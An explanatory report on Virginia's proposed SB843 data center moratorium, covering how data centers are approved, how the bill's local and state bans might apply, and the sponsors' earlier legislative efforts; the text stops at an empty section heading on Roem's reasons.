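# Virginia's SB843: a proposed three-year statewide moratorium on new data centers

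## Data centers in Virginia and how one gets approved

State Senator Russet Perry, a Democrat from Loudoun County, released Senate Bill 843 (SB843) on October 13, 2026, with Senator Danica Roem, a Democrat from Prince William County. The bill would stop Virginia's counties, cities, towns and state agencies from approving new data centers, according to Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026). The moratorium would run from July 1, 2027 to July 1, 2030 if the bill becomes law in the legislative session that opens in January 2027.

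### What a data center is

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run online services, such as email, video streaming, card payments and AI models. Most look like warehouses from the outside. They range from a few thousand square feet to more than a million, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the Virginia legislature's research body. JLARC staff interviewed more than 150 companies, officials, residents and experts for the study and hired consultants to model the state's economy and electric grid.

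A data center needs far more electricity than a warehouse of the same size. The computers run day and night, and they give off so much heat that the building needs industrial cooling equipment, which also uses power. JLARC puts a small data center at 5 to 20 megawatts (MW) and a larger one at 100 MW or more. A Virginia town of 10,000 people draws about 10 MW. Customers such as banks and hospitals expect the computers never to go down, so every site keeps its own backup power. In Virginia that nearly always means diesel generators, some as big as a trailer, and the average site has permits for 54 of them.

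Some companies, such as banks and insurers, run data centers for their own use. Others own the building and rent out space, often to 20 or more tenants. The largest data centers, called hyperscale, serve the big technology companies. Four of those companies (Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft) account for much of the American data center industry. Developers increasingly put several hyperscale buildings on one campus, and a few of these campuses need more than a gigawatt (1,000 MW) of power.

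Because of AI, companies want more data centers, and each one needs more power. Ordinary servers rely on central processing units. AI servers usually add graphics processing units, chips that perform many calculations at once and use more electricity. JLARC found that by 2024 demand for data centers had surged as businesses adopted AI tools, on top of steady growth in streaming, online shopping and cloud software. *Data Center Boom* (Murph, 2026), an article in the District of Columbia Bar's magazine, dates the change to November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

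### Why they gathered in Loudoun County

Loudoun County lies in the outer suburbs of Washington, D.C. Early data-processing firms settled in Northern Virginia in the mid-twentieth century to be near their federal government customers. In 1992 several network providers set up MAE-East, one of the first internet exchanges (places where separate networks exchange traffic), in an office building in neighboring Fairfax County. America Online, Verizon and others soon arrived and invested in fiber-optic cable and power infrastructure in Loudoun, which was then mostly forest and farmland.

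In the 2000s, a company looking for a site could find fast fiber, cheap and reliable electricity, and open land in one part of Virginia. Data takes time to travel, a delay called latency, and even a small delay is a problem for something like a financial transaction. Data centers close together could exchange data faster, which gave newcomers a reason to build near the others. Contractors and electricians who knew the work were also already there. Location matters less for some AI work, such as training a large language model, which a company can do far from its users. JLARC expected this to make more remote parts of the state practical for data centers.

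A sales tax exemption also helped attract data centers to Virginia. Since 2010, qualifying data centers have been able to buy equipment such as servers, cooling systems and generators without paying the tax. JLARC found that about 90 percent of the industry used the exemption, and MultiState (2026), which tracks state legislation, put its value at $1.6 billion a year. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported that in the 2026 budget talks, the state Senate proposed ending the exemption on January 1, 2027, eight years ahead of schedule. The House of Delegates wanted to keep it and add environmental conditions, and the disagreement delayed the state budget.

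"Data Center Alley" is the stretch of eastern Loudoun County north of Dulles International Airport, centered on Ashburn. According to Murph, it has 51 million square feet of data centers, the largest concentration in the world.

Counts of Virginia's data centers do not all measure the same thing. Murph's figure of about 250 for Loudoun covers existing data centers, while the statewide figure of over 680, from a photo caption in Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026), also includes planned ones. Subtracting the first from the second therefore does not give the number operating in the rest of Virginia. In 2024, JLARC counted about 150 sites with around 340 buildings, and roughly half of the industry was in Loudoun. A site can be a single small building or a campus of seven. Half of 150 sites would be only 75, so the 250 in Loudoun is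 almost certainly a count of buildings. JLARC's 340 buildings were all standing, whereas the 680 includes planned facilities, so the difference does not mean that the industry doubled in two years.

### The utilities, the grid operator and the state agencies

A locality controls the land under a data center. It does not control the electricity, and there the list of players is longer.

Dominion Energy is one of Virginia's two investor-owned electric utilities. It owns high-voltage lines across Northern and Central Virginia, where companies are building most of the new data centers.

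The electric cooperatives are not-for-profit utilities owned by their customers. The Northern Virginia and Mecklenburg cooperatives serve data centers. Most cooperatives plan to buy power for these customers on the wholesale market rather than build plants.

PJM Interconnection runs that market, along with the electric grid for 13 states, including Virginia, and the District of Columbia. PJM decides what new transmission the region needs, but it owns no power plants and cannot order anyone to build one. Federal regulators oversee PJM, so Virginia cannot change PJM's rules.

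Two state agencies matter most. The State Corporation Commission (SCC) sets electricity rates and approves power plants and large transmission lines. The Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) issues air and water permits.

### One project, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to build a 100 MW data center in eastern Loudoun. Some of the approvals it needs are discretionary, so officials can reject a project even if it breaks no rule. For the others, staff must approve any application that meets written standards. The steps overlap in practice, but this is the usual order.

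**Zoning.** A locality's zoning ordinance divides its land into districts and lists what an owner may build in each. If data centers are a by-right use in the district, the developer doesn't need a zoning vote, and the locality cannot demand anything the ordinance does not already require. If the ordinance allows them only by special exception (many localities call it a special use permit), the elected board votes on each project, often after a public hearing. If the district prohibits them, the developer must ask for a rezoning, which always requires a public hearing and a vote. Both votes are discretionary, and the board can bargain for changes, such as lower buildings or a wider gap between the building and its neighbors, before it agrees.

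For most of the industry's history, data centers in much of Loudoun needed no such vote. In 2000 the county's zoning administrator decided that a data center counted as an office building. In 2014 the county made data centers a by-right use in 5 of its 41 zoning districts. According to Michael Turner, vice chair of the county's Board of Supervisors, developers started to run out of industrial land around 2015 and bought parcels in office parks, which planners had intended to be among houses. Turner told Murph that the by-right rule covered those parcels too, so a company needed only a permit from county staff to start work.

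The supervisors voted 7 to 2 on March 18, 2025, to end by-right approval for data centers. The hypothetical developer therefore needs a special exception, which requires a staff review, public hearings and a final vote by the board. Turner said some older projects keep their by-right status but lose it if their owners make any substantive change to the plans.

A project can change a lot at this stage. In early 2022, the company Vantage applied to build VA2, a 354,502-square-foot data center on 18 acres in Sterling, in eastern Loudoun. Seventeen of those acres were already zoned industrial, and one was zoned for single-family houses. A few months later, Vantage asked for a rezoning and for a special exception that would let it build 803,085 square feet, more than twice the original size. The county approved the request. Murph still describes VA2 as a by-right project, which fits the first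 application better than the second.

**Site plan.** Next the developer submits a detailed drawing showing where the buildings, roads, drainage and generators will go. County staff check it against the ordinance and any conditions the board attached. Staff can send a plan back for corrections, but they have no discretion to reject one that complies, even if neighbors object. For a by-right project, this is the main local review of the site.

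**Building permit.** The county's building department then checks the construction plans against the statewide building code, which covers areas such as structure, wiring and fire safety. This decision is not discretionary either. Construction takes about 12 to 18 months for a single building and can take five years or more for a full campus.

**Air permit.** A new development needs an air permit from DEQ if it could emit more than 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and data centers with diesel backup generators usually exceed that threshold. DEQ issues one permit for the whole site, which caps yearly emissions and limits when and for how long the generators may run. Nearly all Virginia data centers use a type of generator that may run only in emergencies and for maintenance tests. In 2023 the industry emitted 7 percent of what its permits allowed.

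DEQ's engineers use judgment in setting these limits, which are stricter in Northern Virginia, where the federal ozone standard has long been hard to meet. But the engineers work from federal and state air-quality rules and do not decide whether the county needs another data center. DEQ also controls large withdrawals from rivers and groundwater, though this seldom adds a step for the developer, because most data centers buy their water from a local utility that already holds the permit. JLARC found only two data centers with their own withdrawal permits.

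**Electric service.** The developer also has to reach an agreement with Dominion or a cooperative, depending on whose territory the land is in. Before connecting a customer this large, the owner of the transmission lines must study whether the network can carry the extra load (the electricity that customers draw). If the study finds that the network needs a new line or substation, the data center has to wait until the new equipment is working. Dominion's contracts also set minimum payments so that the customer covers the cost of the local equipment Dominion installs for it.

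Virginia law requires a utility to serve every customer in its territory, but gives it a good deal of discretion about when. In 2022 Dominion stopped connecting new data centers in Loudoun for three months while it dealt with overloaded transmission, and nobody raised a legal objection. JLARC found it less clear whether a utility could delay service because of a shortage of power plants, and representatives of one cooperative thought they could not. JLARC recommended that the legislature give utilities explicit authority to delay service, but not to deny it. Some people JLARC interviewed wanted the state to decide whether a large data center should be served at all. JLARC thought the SCC's existing case process could in theory handle such decisions, but that the change would break with the way American utilities have always worked and might not survive in court.

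A developer that cannot wait for the grid can try to generate its own power. Vantage's VA2 data center runs on eight gas turbines. Greg Pirio, who lives about 200 yards from a data center in Sterling, told Murph that VA2 is the only data center in Loudoun without a connection to Dominion's grid. He said residents had heard nothing about a power plant when Vantage presented the project to them. Vantage calls the turbines a temporary measure until grid capacity becomes available.

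If a data center, or more often a cluster of them, needs a large new **transmission line**, the utility has to apply to the SCC. The commissioners take evidence and public comments, then decide whether the line is necessary and where it should run. DEQ supplies an environmental review. The decision is discretionary, but it covers only the line, not the data centers it would serve. Major transmission projects often take five to seven years, several times as long as building a data center.

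The Golden–Mars power line in Loudoun, named for the two substations it would connect, went through this process in 2026. Dominion dropped every underground route from its plans about a month before it applied to the SCC, according to Bryan Turner, a lawyer for the Loudoun Valley Estates homeowners' association. Dominion preferred an overhead route that ran closer to two schools and affected fewer homes, but the county school board refused to grant it the land rights. On June 29 the SCC ruled that underground lines were not feasible and approved a backup route through Loudoun Valley Estates, which would put a 185-foot pole in resident Vicky Hu's backyard. The school board and the homeowners each asked the commission to reconsider. It declined, so the next step in challenging the order would be an appeal to the Virginia Supreme Court. If Hu keeps refusing to let the line cross her land, Dominion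 would have to sue in the county's circuit court to take the right by eminent domain, and pay her for her property's lost value.

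## What SB843 would prohibit, and for how long

SB843 would stop new data centers through two bans, one on local approvals and one on state approvals. Both would run for three years from July 1, 2027.

Perry released the bill as a draft, so its wording could change before or during the 2027 session. Five news outlets described its provisions in the week after the release. They agree on the basic idea but differ on details that matter to developers. Thompson (2026), in *State Senator Files Legislation for Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers*, describes a pause on approving data centers, while Williamsburg Yorktown Daily describes a moratorium on building them. Under a pause on approvals, a company that already has its approvals could still be building in 2028. Potomac Local News, summarizing a story in the newspaper Loudoun Now, published the fullest list of provisions. All of them limit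 approvals, so Thompson's description is probably more accurate.

### The ban on local approvals

According to Potomac Local News, SB843 would stop a locality from granting a data center any of four approvals: a site plan, a rezoning, a special use permit or a special exception. *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia* (Scott, 2026) also lists a plan of development, some Virginia localities' term for a site plan. The ban would therefore cover both votes by elected boards and county staff's reviews of drawings.

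The site plan is probably the most important item on the list, because by-right projects need one even though they don't need a board vote. SB843 would therefore hold up any of Loudoun's older by-right projects that still lacked a site plan on July 1, 2027. The county's supervisors cannot vote those projects down today.

The same five approvals appear in the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1515* (2026), a narrower moratorium bill. A House subcommittee voted to carry it over to 2027, according to Cardinal News' *New governor could see new versions of old bills* (2026). HB1515 would forbid only "final approval," so staff could keep reviewing applications. Press accounts of SB843 do not include the word "final," but they also do not describe a ban on filing or reviewing applications. If SB843 contains no such ban, a county could hold its public hearings in the spring of 2030 and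 vote in the first week of July.

Virginia law also gives localities a deadline to act on site plans, and a developer can go to court if a locality misses it. The moratorium would presumably override the deadline, but none of the coverage explains how. Depending on how it would, a county might have to reject a complete application rather than hold it until 2030.

It is also unclear whether a county could still issue **building permits**. Neither Potomac Local News nor Scott lists them, but Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reports that localities, DEQ and the SCC could not approve any data center building permits. DEQ and the SCC don't issue building permits, so the phrase is probably shorthand for approvals in general. If it is accurate, a developer with an approved site plan but no building permit on June 30, 2027, would have to wait three years; otherwise, the developer could start construction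 that July.

A company that puts servers into an existing warehouse or office building might not need any of the five local approvals, depending on the locality's rules for a change of use. The second ban could still apply if the company needed, for example, an air permit for generators.

The local ban would apply everywhere in Virginia. None of the reports mentions an opt-out for counties that want data centers.

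### The ban on state approvals

Under the second ban, state agencies could not give a data center project "any permit, certificate, registration, license, or other approval," whether for its location or for its development. Potomac Local News also lists electric distribution service, interconnection (the physical hookup to the grid), on-site generation and "related services." Williamsburg Yorktown Daily names DEQ and the SCC as the affected agencies, and Scott adds any other state agency.

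This ban could hold up a project that already has every local approval it needs. If a county approves a site plan in May 2027 but DEQ is still working on the air permit when the moratorium begins, the developer cannot get permission for its diesel generators. The developer could redesign the project with fewer generators or with batteries to stay below the emissions threshold for an air permit, but a data center can give up only so much backup power. A redesign might also require changes to the site plan, which the county could no longer approve.

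The ban on approvals for on-site generation would also make it hard to build more data centers like VA2, Vantage's gas-powered facility in Sterling. A new project that couldn't get power from Dominion would not be able to get a state permit for its own plant either.

The moratorium may also affect data centers that are already running, since an operator that wants to add or replace generators may need DEQ to change its air permit. Potomac Local News describes the state ban as applying to data center development in general, without the word "new." Krishnan (2026), in *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium*, describes a block on permits for new data centers and related energy infrastructure, which suggests that routine changes at existing ones could continue. The bill would need to make this clear, since a literal ban on all data center permits could keep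 an operator from replacing an old diesel generator with a cleaner one.

The part about **electric distribution service** is harder to interpret. Distribution lines are the lower-voltage lines that carry power from a substation to customers. Dominion and the electric cooperatives are not state agencies, so a ban on state approvals might not stop them from connecting a finished building unless some of the work needed the SCC's consent. But Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reports that SB843 would also prevent the "advance" of distribution lines and on-site power projects that serve only data centers, which sounds more like a ban on the work itself.

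A company could finish its building in 2028 under either reading, but it could get electricity only under the first. Dominion would also need to know whether SB843 suspends its legal duty to serve every customer in its territory, but the reports don't cover this.

Because of the word "solely," the ban would not apply to power lines that also serve other customers. It would cover a line that runs from a substation to one data center campus and nowhere else, but not a line that also supplies a neighborhood, even if the neighborhood used a tiny share of the power. A utility could perhaps avoid the ban by connecting a few shops to the line. No report explains who would decide whether the ban applies to a line, or whether they would consider the customers connected on the day it opens or those the utility expects later.

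The exception could be very large for high-voltage transmission lines, because most of them are part of a network that carries power to many kinds of customers. A utility may need a new line mainly because of data centers and still be able to show that it serves other people. Transmission lines aren't on Potomac Local News' list, though "related services" might include some of them. The general ban on certificates might too, since the SCC's approval for a large line is formally a certificate of public convenience and necessity. Residents who want SB843 to stop big overhead lines probably can't count on it. The bill would come too late to stop the Golden–Mars line, which the SCC has already approved.

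### The dates, and whether anyone would have to write a plan

SB843 would take effect on July 1, the usual date for new Virginia laws and 261 days after Perry released the draft. Until then, localities and state agencies could keep approving data centers as they do now. This gives developers a reason to hurry and counties that like data centers a reason to help them. The coverage does not mention an earlier cutoff, such as refusing projects filed after the bill became public.

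The moratorium would end on July 1, 2030, without another vote. The press accounts don't mention any link between that date and the state of the grid. Unless the legislature repealed or extended the ban, it would last until that date even if new power plants and lines were ready in 2029, and would end then even if they were not.

Potomac Local News' summary of its story describes the pause as time for Virginia to develop a plan covering the grid, transmission and the effects on ratepayers (the people and businesses that pay regulated electricity bills). But the provisions it lists don't include such a plan, and none of the other reports mentions a requirement to write one. The plan therefore seems to be the purpose of the moratorium rather than something the bill requires.

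An Oklahoma bill includes such a requirement in its moratorium. According to The McCarville Report's *Sacchieri Bill Proposes Moratorium on New Data Centers*, Senate Bill 1488 would pause construction until November 1, 2029, and direct the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, to study how large data centers affect water supplies, utility rates, property values and site selection. The commission would have to send lawmakers its findings and recommendations.

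No one has reported an equivalent assignment in SB843. Virginia's legislature could order a study in a separate bill or in the budget, and the SCC could do some of the work under its existing powers. Otherwise, localities could go back to approving data centers under the same rules after three years.

### What would count as a new data center

None of the five reports gives SB843's definition of a data center or mentions a minimum size. SB843 may use the same definition as HB1515, since it seems to use the same list of local approvals, but that is only a guess. HB1515 takes its definition from section 58.1-3506 of the state code, which concerns property taxes, and adds no size threshold of its own. BillTrack50 (2026), a bill-tracking service, summarizes the tax definition as generally covering facilities that house computer systems and their components. An unrelated bill on where data centers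 may go, LegiScan's *VA SB1078* (2023), took its definition from the same section.

Without a size threshold, a broad definition of "data center" could stop a bank or hospital from building a small 5 MW facility for its own records. A New York bill avoids most of this problem by covering only data centers that can use 20 MW or more, according to DLA Piper's *New York proposes moratorium on data center permits* (2026).

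Virginia's existing law has a higher threshold. The Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026) applies to facilities that need at least 100 MW. If SB843 used that number, a developer could avoid the moratorium by proposing a 99 MW building, or possibly by splitting a large project into several smaller applications. The existing law also relies on the amount of power that the applicant "reasonably anticipates" when it files. It counts only power from a retail electric utility, so a data center that planned to generate all of its own electricity would seem to fall outside it. That exception would be odd in a moratorium, especially one also meant to stop on-site generation.

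None of the reports explains whether SB843's moratorium on "new" data centers would cover expansions, such as adding a third building to a campus that has two, or enlarging a single building. JLARC counts a whole campus as one site, and a zoning official could reasonably do the same. If SB843 allowed expansions, companies with half-finished campuses could keep building while competitors with undeveloped land could not. If it treated every additional building as a new data center, a company might have to leave much of a planned campus empty for three years.

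The coverage also does not mention an exemption for pending applications. As Potomac Local News and Scott describe it, the ban depends on when a locality would approve a project, so a developer that applied in 2025 and was still waiting on July 1, 2027, would be treated the same as one that applied on June 30, 2027.

**Existing approvals** look safer, since no report describes SB843 as canceling any. The New York bill also leaves existing permits in place, but it would apply to any additional permits an unfinished data center needs, even if construction has begun. The state ban in SB843 might have the same effect, because it would apply to "any permit" and has no reported exception for buildings under construction.

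### Three imaginary projects in 2028

Suppose SB843 passes as the press describes it, and three companies each want to build a 100 MW data center in eastern Loudoun. They have similar land and plans but are at different stages when the moratorium begins.

**The first company has all its permits by June 2027.** It has a special exception from the county board, an approved site plan, a building permit and a DEQ air permit, plus an agreement with Dominion for electric service. The company could probably keep building. If it broke ground in June 2027 and took the usual 12 to 18 months, it would finish between June and December 2028.

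The main risk for this company is needing another approval later. If a customer asked for more generators in 2028, DEQ might be unable to change the air permit. If the company had to move its substation to another corner of the property, it might need an amended site plan, which the county might be unable to approve. The reports don't distinguish between a first approval and a small correction to an old one, so it would be sensible for the company to finish its design before July 2027 and avoid changing it.

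A data center could also have trouble getting electricity. A signed agreement with Dominion would not help much if the line to the building served no other customers and still needed an SCC certificate. Even if the line needed no certificate, SB843 might keep Dominion from building the last stretch of distribution line under the broader description of the bill in Williamsburg Yorktown Daily. Under the narrower description in Potomac Local News, Dominion could build that stretch if it needed no further state approval.

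A large campus would be less protected than this single building. If the company had a site plan for only the first two of five buildings, it could finish those two, but it would need the county's approval for the other three because the original board vote for the whole campus would not be enough.

**The second company has a rezoning but no site plan.** The county board approved the rezoning in 2026, and on July 1, 2027, the company's engineers are still designing the building. The company could not build the data center in 2028, because the county could not approve the site plan.

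The company would still own the land, and there are no reports that it would lose its rezoning. It could finish the drawings and perhaps submit them for staff to review before the moratorium ended. It could also build something else that the zoning allows, such as a warehouse, since SB843 concerns only data centers. Or it could argue in court that its rezoning and spending give it a vested right, meaning legal protection against later rule changes. A company with by-right land, which never needed a board vote, would face much the same wait if it had no site plan.

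**The third company has filed nothing.** In 2028 it could look for land, sign an option to buy it, talk to the neighbors and hire engineers. It could ask Dominion to study whether the grid can carry another 100 MW, as long as SB843 doesn't stop utilities from doing so. The county might accept an application and start reviewing it. But until July 2030, the board could not grant the special exception and county staff could not approve the site plan.

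Even if this company received every approval on July 1, 2030, construction would take at least another 12 months, so the company could not open before July 2031. In practice it would take longer. The second company would already have its rezoning and drawings, and county staff would have three years of other applications to work through.

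## Perry's earlier bills and her reasons for a moratorium

In January 2025, before she called for a moratorium, Perry led a bipartisan group of legislators who wanted data centers to keep coming to Virginia, but under stricter state rules. Most of the proposed rules failed over the next two sessions, including two of Perry's own bills on who pays for the industry's power infrastructure.

### 2023 and 2024: bills that waited for a study

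In 2023, when Roem was still in the House of Delegates, she and Senator Chap Petersen, a Democrat from Fairfax County, sponsored several data center bills. Three of them targeted the PW Digital Gateway, a plan for 27.6 million square feet of data centers on 2,139 acres in western Prince William County, according to InsideNoVa's *Legislation to regulate Va. data centers faltering*.

Three of Roem's measures died in House committees. One would have set stormwater rules for data centers within a mile of state or federal land. A subcommittee tabled it (set it aside, which usually kills a bill) by 6 votes to 1, without discussion. Another called for the state's energy department to study the industry's effects. A committee tabled it 3 to 2, and the committee's chairman said he had received more email about the study than about almost anything else. The third, which lost 11 to 9, would have extended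 the SCC's approval requirement to smaller transmission lines along Northern Virginia highways. InsideNoVa reported that the votes against the first two came mainly from legislators whose areas had few or no data centers.

Petersen wanted to bar data centers within a mile of a national park, state park or historic site. A Senate committee sent his bill to another committee, which he took as a bad sign.

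In 2024 legislators introduced 17 data center bills and voted on none of them, according to Piedmont Environmental Council's *General Assembly has opportunity to create a Smarter Digital Future for Virginia* (2025). Royal Examiner reported in January 2024 that one of them, Senator Subramanyam's, would have had the SCC check whether utilities were spreading the cost of data centers' transmission lines too widely among their customers. Perry later took up the same question.

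The legislature had reason to wait because it had asked JLARC to study the industry, and the report was not due until the end of the year. Perry, who was in the Senate at the time, later said that "we passed by every single data center bill for a study," and that with the study finished, legislators had a duty to act.

### The 2025 package

JLARC published its report on December 9, 2024. On January 14, 2025, Perry held a press conference in Richmond with Roem and five delegates, including Michael Webert, a Republican from Fauquier County. According to Bisnow's *Virginia Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Push To Stem Data Center Growth*, she said she did not aim to stop data center development. She wanted policies that weighed economic opportunity against natural resources and fairness to ratepayers, and she called the package a framework for responsible growth.

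The package had the same four aims that the Piedmont Environmental Council, a land conservation group, was lobbying for. The legislators' press release, *Virginia Legislators Unite for Bold and Bipartisan Data Center Reforms* (2025), listed the council's media contact. A handout, *Four Pillars of Responsible Data Center Growth*, set out most of the bills.

| Aim | Bill | What it would have done | How it ended |
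|---|---|---|---|
| Protect other customers | SB960, HB2101 | Have the SCC find out whether other customers were subsidizing data centers, and write rules to prevent it | Perry let SB960 die; HB2101 did not pass |
| Disclosure | HB2035 | Make large facilities report their energy use, water use and emissions to DEQ, which would publish the figures | Did not pass |
| Disclosure | HB1601 | Require a noise study before a locality could approve a very large facility | Passed; the governor vetoed it |
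| State review | HB2027 | Require SCC approval for facilities above 25 MW | Did not pass |
| Efficiency | HB2578 | Tie the sales tax exemption to clean energy and efficiency standards | Did not pass |

Perry sponsored SB960 with Richard Stuart, a Republican senator. The original bill would have required the SCC to decide during 2025 whether other customers were unreasonably subsidizing data centers and, if so, to write rules to "eliminate or minimize" the subsidy. Delegate Irene Shin had a similar bill in the House, HB2084. Amendments and a conference between the two chambers made the bills identical and removed the words "data center." The final text required the SCC to consider whether new classes of customer would be reasonable. Perry told Cardinal News that the commission could already do that, so she let SB960 die rather than put her name on it. Shin's bill passed.

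Roem had a similar experience with SB1047, which the legislature turned into a study. She had wanted the biggest electricity users, those above 25 MW, to work with utilities on cutting or shifting their use when the grid was under strain.

In March 2025, Cardinal News reported that four of about 20 data center bills had survived. "We didn't do nearly enough," Perry said. Glenn Youngkin, the Republican governor, later vetoed the site assessment measure and Roem's study. He had told the legislature in January that communities would reach different conclusions about data centers and that "these must be their decisions."

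### What happened in 2026

Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, replaced Youngkin in January 2026, which removed one obstacle but left the others. Josh Thomas, a Democratic delegate from Prince William County who sponsored several of the main bills, told Cardinal News (2026) that he saw no clear change in which legislators were for or against new rules, but thought good bills could now become law.

Perry returned to the subsidy question with SB339, which covered only transmission costs. The bill would have given the Virginia State Corporation Commission until January 1, 2027, to determine whether other customers of Dominion and Appalachian Power, another large investor-owned utility, were unreasonably subsidizing the lines that serve data centers, according to the commission's *Fiscal Impact Statement for Proposed Legislation* (2026). Clean Virginia (2026), an advocacy group that supported the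 bill, said it would have led the commission to divide the costs more fairly.

The House had killed a companion bill, Delegate Michelle Maldonado's HB658, by the second week of February. SB339 passed the Senate by a large majority, but a House subcommittee stopped it on March 3. Clean Virginia described the bill as killed, though the House Labor and Commerce Committee formally continued it to the next session on March 5, according to *SB339* (2026), a page from VPAP, which tracks Virginia legislation. Either way, the SCC would not have to answer Perry's question by the date she had set.

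Thomas's HB153 revived the site assessment measure that Youngkin had vetoed. A developer seeking a rezoning or special exception for a data center of 100 MW or more must now study how its noise would affect homes and schools within 500 feet. The locality may also ask for a study of the effects on water, farmland, parks, historic sites and forests. The House passed its version 90 to 7. In a Christopher Newport University poll released the same week, 81 percent of Virginians wanted a law requiring noise studies for data centers near homes or schools.

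Roem sponsored the Senate companion, SB94, which was stricter at first. It would have let localities approve data centers only on land zoned or used for industry, according to *SB 94 (Roem)*, a summary by the water industry group Virginia AWWA. The Senate passed SB94 21 to 18. A March 2 draft of HB153 still included the industrial-land rule, with an exception for some data centers inside larger developments. But accounts of the final bills mention only assessments and disclosures, so legislators probably removed the rule. Roem said on the Senate floor that "we should strengthen this" and called the version that could pass "the bare minimum," according to Royal Examiner's *Data Center Bills Dominated This Year's General Assembly. Here's What Passed* (2026). Spanberger signed both bills.

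The March draft of HB153 left local zoning authority intact, so a county could still approve a project despite alarming results from a noise study. The assessment also applied only to projects requiring a board vote. A by-right project that needed only a site plan would have been exempt, whereas SB843 would cover site plans too.

**State review of large projects.** HB155, also from Thomas, and SB619, from Senator Kannan Srinivasan of Loudoun, would have changed the approval process much more. Developers would have needed a certificate from the SCC for any facility requiring more than 25 MW. The commission would have considered whether the grid had enough capacity, whether other customers' bills would rise, and how the project would affect the environment and public health, and it could have attached conditions. Developers who invested in clean energy or agreed to cut their power use when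 demand was high could have received a faster review.

Thomas argued that counties were approving land uses without anyone checking whether the state could supply the power. He had told Cardinal News in 2025 that two planned projects in Prince William would each need about a gigawatt, roughly the output of the Lake Anna nuclear plant, and that "there's no math that works" to supply either of them.

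Dominion opposed HB155. Its representative, Christine Noonan, said the bill "improperly inserts the SCC into local siting decisions" and that the commission already had authority over the queue of large customers waiting for power, according to Royal Examiner's *General Assembly Nixes Bills That Required Data Centers to Get SCC Certificate*. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said another review would slow projects and create regulatory uncertainty.

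Dominion had a point about local control, since under HB155 a county could approve a data center and the SCC could then refuse it a certificate. But Thomas and Srinivasan said localities would keep all their existing powers. A county board is also poorly placed to judge whether the whole grid can carry another project, and Dominion isn't well placed to refuse one because it has a legal duty to serve. JLARC's doubts about whether state review would hold up in court were probably a better objection.

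The House tabled HB155 in February. SB619 passed the Senate with votes from both parties, but a House subcommittee tabled it in March. The committee agreed to write to the SCC and ask how a review program might work. Srinivasan took the letter as a sign of interest, and both sponsors hoped to try again in 2027.

Thomas wondered aloud whether legislators had the political will to tell a valuable industry that "you might need to slow down." Seven months after the House tabled SB619, Perry proposed a three-year statewide moratorium on new data centers.

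### Perry's case in October 2026

In her statement releasing SB843, reported by Potomac Local News, Perry said the industry had grown "unchecked and without guardrails for years" while families faced rising electric bills and "massive transmission lines threaten our homes, schools, churches, and farms." She said the state should stop "rubber-stamping" new projects because it "can't even manage the ones already built."

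Perry had made most of these arguments before. In January 2025 she said that data centers were operating "without guardrails" and that a handful of districts, including her own, were bearing most of the costs. Her proposed remedy then was a package of rules.

Her reported remarks don't explain why she gave up on that approach, but what happened to earlier bills may. She had tried twice to make the SCC examine whether households were subsidizing data centers. The first time, legislators amended her bill until she thought it did nothing, and the second time the House postponed it. The strongest bill on state review had also failed twice, as HB2027 and then as HB155. A ban with fixed dates would not depend on the SCC's findings, and it might be harder to weaken through amendments, although legislators could still add exemptions.

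SB843 could also be a negotiating tactic, since a House that dislikes a three-year ban might accept an SCC review of large projects as a milder alternative. Perry hasn't said that this is her plan. Other legislators also wanted a pause. Several moratorium bills were waiting for the 2027 session, and some lawmakers thought the governor's plan was too weak, according to Virginia Mercury's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (2026).

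Transmission lines had also become a more pressing problem in Loudoun. The SCC approved the Golden–Mars route through Loudoun Valley Estates less than four months before Perry released SB843. Her published remarks do not name that line, but homes and schools were at the center of the dispute over it. SB960 and SB339 would have done little for the homeowners there, because both bills dealt with who pays for infrastructure rather than where it goes. SB843 would reduce the number of new customers who need lines, though it would not directly ban most large lines.

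Perry's remark about managing existing data centers is harder to connect to the bill, because a ban on new approvals would not make running data centers quieter or their generators cleaner. The ban could free some time for county and state staff, and it would stop the problem from growing while legislators worked on it, but someone would still have to write the rules for existing sites.

"Rubber-stamping" is a fair description of by-right approval, but it fits Loudoun less well since the county ended that system in March 2025.

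### Has the legislature left the industry unregulated?

Perry made the strongest version of this claim at her 2025 press conference, where she said "there are no laws to reform." That was an overstatement even then. DEQ already limited emissions from backup generators, and the SCC already ruled on large transmission lines, though neither set of rules was written mainly for data centers. Virginia also had one important law specific to the industry, a sales tax exemption that subsidized data centers. HB2578, part of Perry's own package, would have reformed that exemption.

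By October 2026 the claim was weaker still. Spanberger had signed seven data center bills by early May, according to Virginia Conservation Network's *Bill of the Day* (2026). Two pairs were companions, which leaves five different measures:

- HB153 and SB94 require the site assessments.
- HB284 and SB371 require the SCC to set up programs for data centers to adjust their power use when the grid is strained.
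- HB892 requires an investigation of utilities' forecasts of electricity demand, in case they are too high.
- HB323 has the state's energy department look for ways to use data centers' waste heat.
- HB507 tightens the rules on backup generators. As passed, it told DEQ to refuse air permits sought after July 2026 unless the generators met a cleaner standard, known as Tier IV, or an equivalent.

Legislators also passed SB253, on how utilities divide some grid costs, and in June they approved a tax on the electricity that data centers use.

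The industry is therefore regulated. HB507 in particular is strict, since most of Virginia's data centers have relied on dirtier generators.

The record better supports Perry's word "unchecked," however. None of the five measures lets a state agency turn down a data center because the grid cannot supply it, or limits how many a county can approve. Three mainly produce information: a noise study, a review of forecasts and a plan for waste heat. HB155 would have created the missing check, but the House did not pass it. The Virginia Conservation Network, which supported all seven signed bills, still wrote that the state had no comprehensive oversight of data center development.

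The new laws had also barely begun to apply when Perry spoke. The generator rule was about three months old, and the site assessment in the March draft of HB153 covered only applications filed on or after January 1, 2027. Nearly every data center operating in Virginia was approved before either rule existed, which supports Perry's complaint about the past. An opponent of SB843 could reasonably reply that the state should see how the 2026 laws work before it bans new projects.

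### Roem's reasons

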